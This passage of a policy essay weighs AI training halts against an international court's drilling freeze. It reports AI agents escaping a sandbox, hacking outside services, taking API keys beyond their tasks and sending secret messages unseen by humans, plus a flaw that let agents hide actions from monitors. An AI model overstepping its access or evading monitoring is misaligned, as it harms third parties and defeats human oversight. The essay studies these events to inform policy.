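The harm is also harder to predict than damage to rock. Most training runs produce models that do no lasting damage, so a court would need evidence of what a particular model would be able to do, and nobody can reliably forecast that. Barnett argues that governments should act early because they may recognise a point of no return only after they have passed it. A legislature could reasonably accept that argument, but the Special Chamber would have been less receptive because it required a real and imminent risk. A case against one training run would look more like Côte d'Ivoire's failed environmental claim than its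 successful claim about rock.

The order's reasoning fits research knowledge better. Better training methods are as hard to take back as what Ghana's oil companies had learned about the seabed, and Barnett also classes progress in them as almost impossible to reverse. But people also produce knowledge by using models. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the AI company Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that unreleased versions of its Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which underpins two major security standards. If such an algorithm weakened those standards, a halt on training would not withdraw it.

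Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to ban training models that might be catastrophically dangerous. Every new well in the disputed area would have cut into rock, but not every training run risks irreversible harm, so irreversibility is a much weaker reason to ban all new training.

### Who could be repaid

In 2015, both governments knew that any claim for compensation would likely be Côte d'Ivoire's against Ghana, although the 2017 judgment made it doubtful that Ghana would have owed anything.

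Small AI incidents can work similarly. If a company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) break into another firm's computers, the victim can add up its repair costs and sue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants new laws to leave this remedy in place. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he thinks a company that failed to take proper care should have to pay for the damage even if it obeyed every AI rule.

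Compensation fails as a remedy when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, powerful agents acting against their developers' intentions could build lasting networks of hijacked computers. He thought the economic damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Damage of $200 billion would be about two and a half times the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its November stock market listing, a figure reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei's estimate is one executive's warning and may be far too high, but even a tenth of that damage would bankrupt most companies.

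Victims might also struggle to identify who owes them compensation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it can be unclear whether an incident is attributable to the AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer. Money also cannot compensate people who have died, and if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance of that at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, though such estimates are personal judgements that other experts dispute.

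A halt would also cause losses that nobody could repay. Ghana's oil stayed in the rock until the judgment, but some of the benefits of AI would come too late for the people who needed them. Governments could choose to compensate AI companies for delayed revenue, much as a court might have made Côte d'Ivoire promise to cover Ghana's losses, but they could not compensate a patient who died before a better model helped researchers find a treatment.

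In 2015 the prospect of compensation was a reason to let Ghana's production continue. It is a much weaker reason to let a company train or run a model that could do damage on the scale Amodei describes. The reasoning still holds for an ordinary model, whose failures a company could afford to put right.

### What would break if people lost their models

The judges worried that equipment would deteriorate during a suspension. A stored model does not deteriorate, so a company could switch it off for a year and restart it unchanged. The shutdown would instead endanger the people and services that had come to rely on the model.

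Barnett expects this dependence to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, and he considers it difficult to reverse. Anthropic is an example. Amodei wrote in November that the company was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, partly for security, and that Claude had sped up the work. Mynavi News reported that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading that day. A business that drops its software supplier and relies on an AI model to maintain the replacement cannot easily go back if the model becomes unavailable.

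Computer security may come to depend even more heavily on AI. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, predicts that models will soon drive most security work, including defence against other models. While testing its own defences that autumn, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If governments shut down every advanced model they could reach, they would disable models used for defence, while criminals would keep their copies of published models.

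This is the closest AI equivalent of an untended oil well. A suspension could make an exception for security work, just as the judges could have made one for well maintenance. The security exception would be harder to police, because finding a flaw to fix it begins with the same work as finding one to exploit it.

A halt on training alone would avoid these dangers, because people would keep the models they already had. It would still be expensive for developers. OpenAI reported that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figure. But a developer can soon switch idle training chips to answering customers' questions, whereas Tullow had no such alternative use for the *West Leo*. On this point, the judges' reason for letting ongoing activities continue applies well to AI, and a ban on new work may be easier to bear there than it was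 at TEN.

### AI agents that reached outside systems

Côte d'Ivoire lost its environmental argument because it could not show that Ghana's operations were about to cause serious harm. The evidence about AI systems is much better because it comes mainly from the companies that run them.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of AI models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world. The models used a software vulnerability to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models were running without their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI had expected the sandbox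 to contain them.

In the September incident, a research model exploited a configuration error during training to gain limited internet access and contacted another company's chatbot. Around the same time, it emerged that agents collecting data from US federal government websites had gone beyond their tasks. According to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, they found developers' API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves, on the education department's site. The agents seem to have been doing ordinary work at the time, not undergoing a test of their limits. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Anthropic and Google have also had incidents.

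These events prove that agents can reach systems they have no permission to enter, but not that serious harm is imminent. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei accepted that the July attack did little tangible damage. He fears what a more capable system might do in the same position. A court applying the 2015 standard strictly might still refuse to stop all use of AI agents, but it could no longer say that the applicant had produced almost no evidence.

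A halt on training would have covered only the September incident, and only if the run exceeded the permitted size. It would not have covered the July test, because testing a finished model is inference, not training. It also would not have stopped agents from collecting data on government websites. A halt that began a year earlier might have prevented all three incidents because the models would not have been built, but a halt that begins now would still leave people with today's models.

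The judges required strict and continuous monitoring of the work they let Ghana continue, and OpenAI has voluntarily adopted something similar. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computation as the work being monitored.

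METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, found a weakness in OpenAI's system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The lack of proven danger was a fair reason to let Ghana's contractors continue existing operations. It is also a fair reason to let people keep using a chatbot that only answers questions, but a poor reason to exempt agents that can run programs and reach the internet, regardless of when their training ended.

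### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

The companies' own pauses show how they drew the line when the decision was theirs.

| Period | Company | What it stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | OpenAI | Use of frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or reach the internet through tools | Some research, once new controls were in place |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training and tests |
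| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Apparently, customers' use of released models |
| November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Anthropic | The start of pre-training for its next model | Smaller-scale research and new releases |

OpenAI's first response was almost the opposite of the drilling order. It stopped running existing models, because the danger had appeared in them, and then paused some training. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. In September it again went further than a ban on new work. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes what restarted on 1 October as reinforcement learning and "internal inference", which suggests that customers had kept their access.

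Anthropic's delay looks more like the freeze, since it postpones a new project and leaves existing products alone. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and plans to move more than 100 others.

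Six weeks is very short compared with the 882-day freeze. Amodei calls it substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pace of progress partly supports him. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks may now bring as much progress as three months did then.

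Anthropic is also trying out a restriction on how it uses a finished model, which has no counterpart in the order. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable, though security and safety research can continue. The restriction is based on the theory that AI systems may soon improve their successors with little human involvement. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

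Outsiders have little way to check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The company had already told investors in October that it had delayed pre-training for more than a month. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that the company still released two new models on 9 November. The criticism is fair. Ghana at least had to report to a court whose president could demand documents. Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators access similar to employees' would do much to fix the problem.

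OpenAI paused frontier training twice in three months and resumed each time, which weakens one argument against a halt, that a company cannot stop such training once it has begun. But OpenAI said the September pause hurt its competitive position, and it wants common standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. A few weeks of voluntary pauses are weak evidence that companies could withstand a halt of several years, especially if their rivals kept training.

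### An ending without a judgment

The drilling order needed no exit conditions because the case was already heading to a final judgment, and the order lapsed when the judges gave it. No similar ruling is expected on whether advanced AI has become safe, so governments that imposed a halt would have to decide in advance how it could end.

The companies have been vague about this. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not explained what that would require. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that OpenAI itself conducts before a model can move from research to internal use and then to release. Amodei would tie the pace to checkpoints, so that a model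 that reached a defined level of ability could advance further only with evidence of specific safety properties.

Finke considers how an international limit on training computation might end. The treaties he surveys, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement of 2015, offer little help. They mainly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early, and none lists the conditions under which its purpose would be complete. He therefore grades seven approaches. He gives the most weight to accuracy, meaning that a condition is met only when the risk has fallen, followed by how much freedom of action governments keep.

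| Approach | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom left to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
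| Conditions that a new body proposes later | Not graded | Not graded | High |

The medium grade for an absence of incidents looks too high. Finke himself says that a period without incidents under the limit is only weak evidence that more powerful models would be safe. Someone who wanted to prolong the halt could also cause incidents deliberately. One register counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so governments that waited for zero incidents would have to wait until people stopped using AI to commit crimes.

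Preparedness means progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It scores highest for accuracy but is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. No tester succeeded in all ten, but several people did within five days when the developers opened the challenge to the public. A government that had lifted a halt because the paid testers failed would have lifted it too soon.

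Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Once the governments had accepted the conditions, they could raise the limit in steps. If they had not agreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government could leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

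The plan sensibly allows for how little anyone knows today, but it has a serious weakness. A government that wanted the limit to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. The halt would then expire without anyone having shown that the danger had passed. Finke suggests that the agreement of a smaller group of members might be enough. That would help if the most reluctant government were outside the group, but not much if that government were the United States or China.

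The Special Chamber did not face this problem, because neither Ghana nor Côte d'Ivoire could end the case by refusing to agree. An AI halt could come closer to that arrangement if the new organisation made the final decision. Finke rejects this because the organisation's conditions might be too lax or too strict for some members, and he is probably right that powerful governments would not sign. His version is easier to negotiate, but it would make the end of the halt depend on politics as much as on safety.

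### The case for stopping only training

UC Berkeley statistician William Fithian and philosopher Wesley Holliday want to stop frontier training for about ten years. They and more than two dozen other researchers published their plan in October 2026. In a Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, they explain that under the plan, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips run existing models efficiently but cannot perform some of the operations that training needs.

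Their best argument is practical. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, so governments would have few factories to watch. The public would also keep the models it already uses, and Barnett similarly argues that people will accept restraint more readily if it takes nothing away from them. A limit built into the hardware would also be harder to evade than a promise.

The plan depends on chips that cannot train AI models. Scher and Thiergart rated the idea moderately feasible, with one to four years of work still to do, and warned that people could probably convert some current inference chips to training without much effort. Governments would also have to retire or monitor chips already in data centres, which could still be used for training. An important advantage over the freeze is that manufacturers could design the new chips to run only approved models, giving governments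 some control over the systems they had allowed to keep running.

### The case for stopping more

Supporters of a wider halt cite the incidents to argue that a rule about training would leave much of the danger in place if it comes from what AI agents do when someone runs them. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limits on running AI as well as training it. His example allows up to 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for inference, roughly the full output of 100,000 H100 chips. Those limits would restrict only enormous concentrations of computing power, not ordinary use, so they would not have prevented a break-in like the one at Hugging Face unless the agents had been using computation on that scale.

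Politicians have made broader demands. Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, relies on the July incident, in which more than 1,000 agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and none alerted a human. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, also calls for a ban and argues that governments should not wait for "another warning shot". Such a ban would apply however a company reached superintelligence, whether through a large training run, better methods or more inference. But inspectors can count computing operations much more easily than they can tell when a system has become superintelligent.

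These arguments are strongest for agents with access to outside systems. They are weaker for existing models as a whole, because the 2026 incidents did little lasting damage and a general shutdown would hurt many people who had no part in those incidents.

### The case against any halt

Amodei opposes a halt even though he wants AI companies to slow down. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He has estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment.

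Amodei's point about rival states is a strong argument against a halt in one country. It is a weaker one against an international halt with inspections, though he is right to worry about secret violations. His confidence that developers can make AI safe has less support. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that Anthropic encourages the race it warns about by taking part. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, seem less confident than Amodei. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, they wrote on the same day that humans might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

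In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of a halt. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect its largest effects to take decades, and think people can keep control of it without drastic measures. If they are right, a halt designed for superintelligence would do more harm than good, and governments should focus on resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover from them.

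The events of 2026 give some support to both sides of that dispute. Agents escaped from a sandbox and organised themselves in ways OpenAI had not intended, which electricity does not do. But OpenAI responded with software patches, tighter networks and better monitoring, the kind of repairs Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend. It then tested the repaired system with new teams of agents, which found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still gave limited internet access, and OpenAI fixed those too. Resilience is a good substitute for a halt only as long as people can repair flaws as fast as the models find them.
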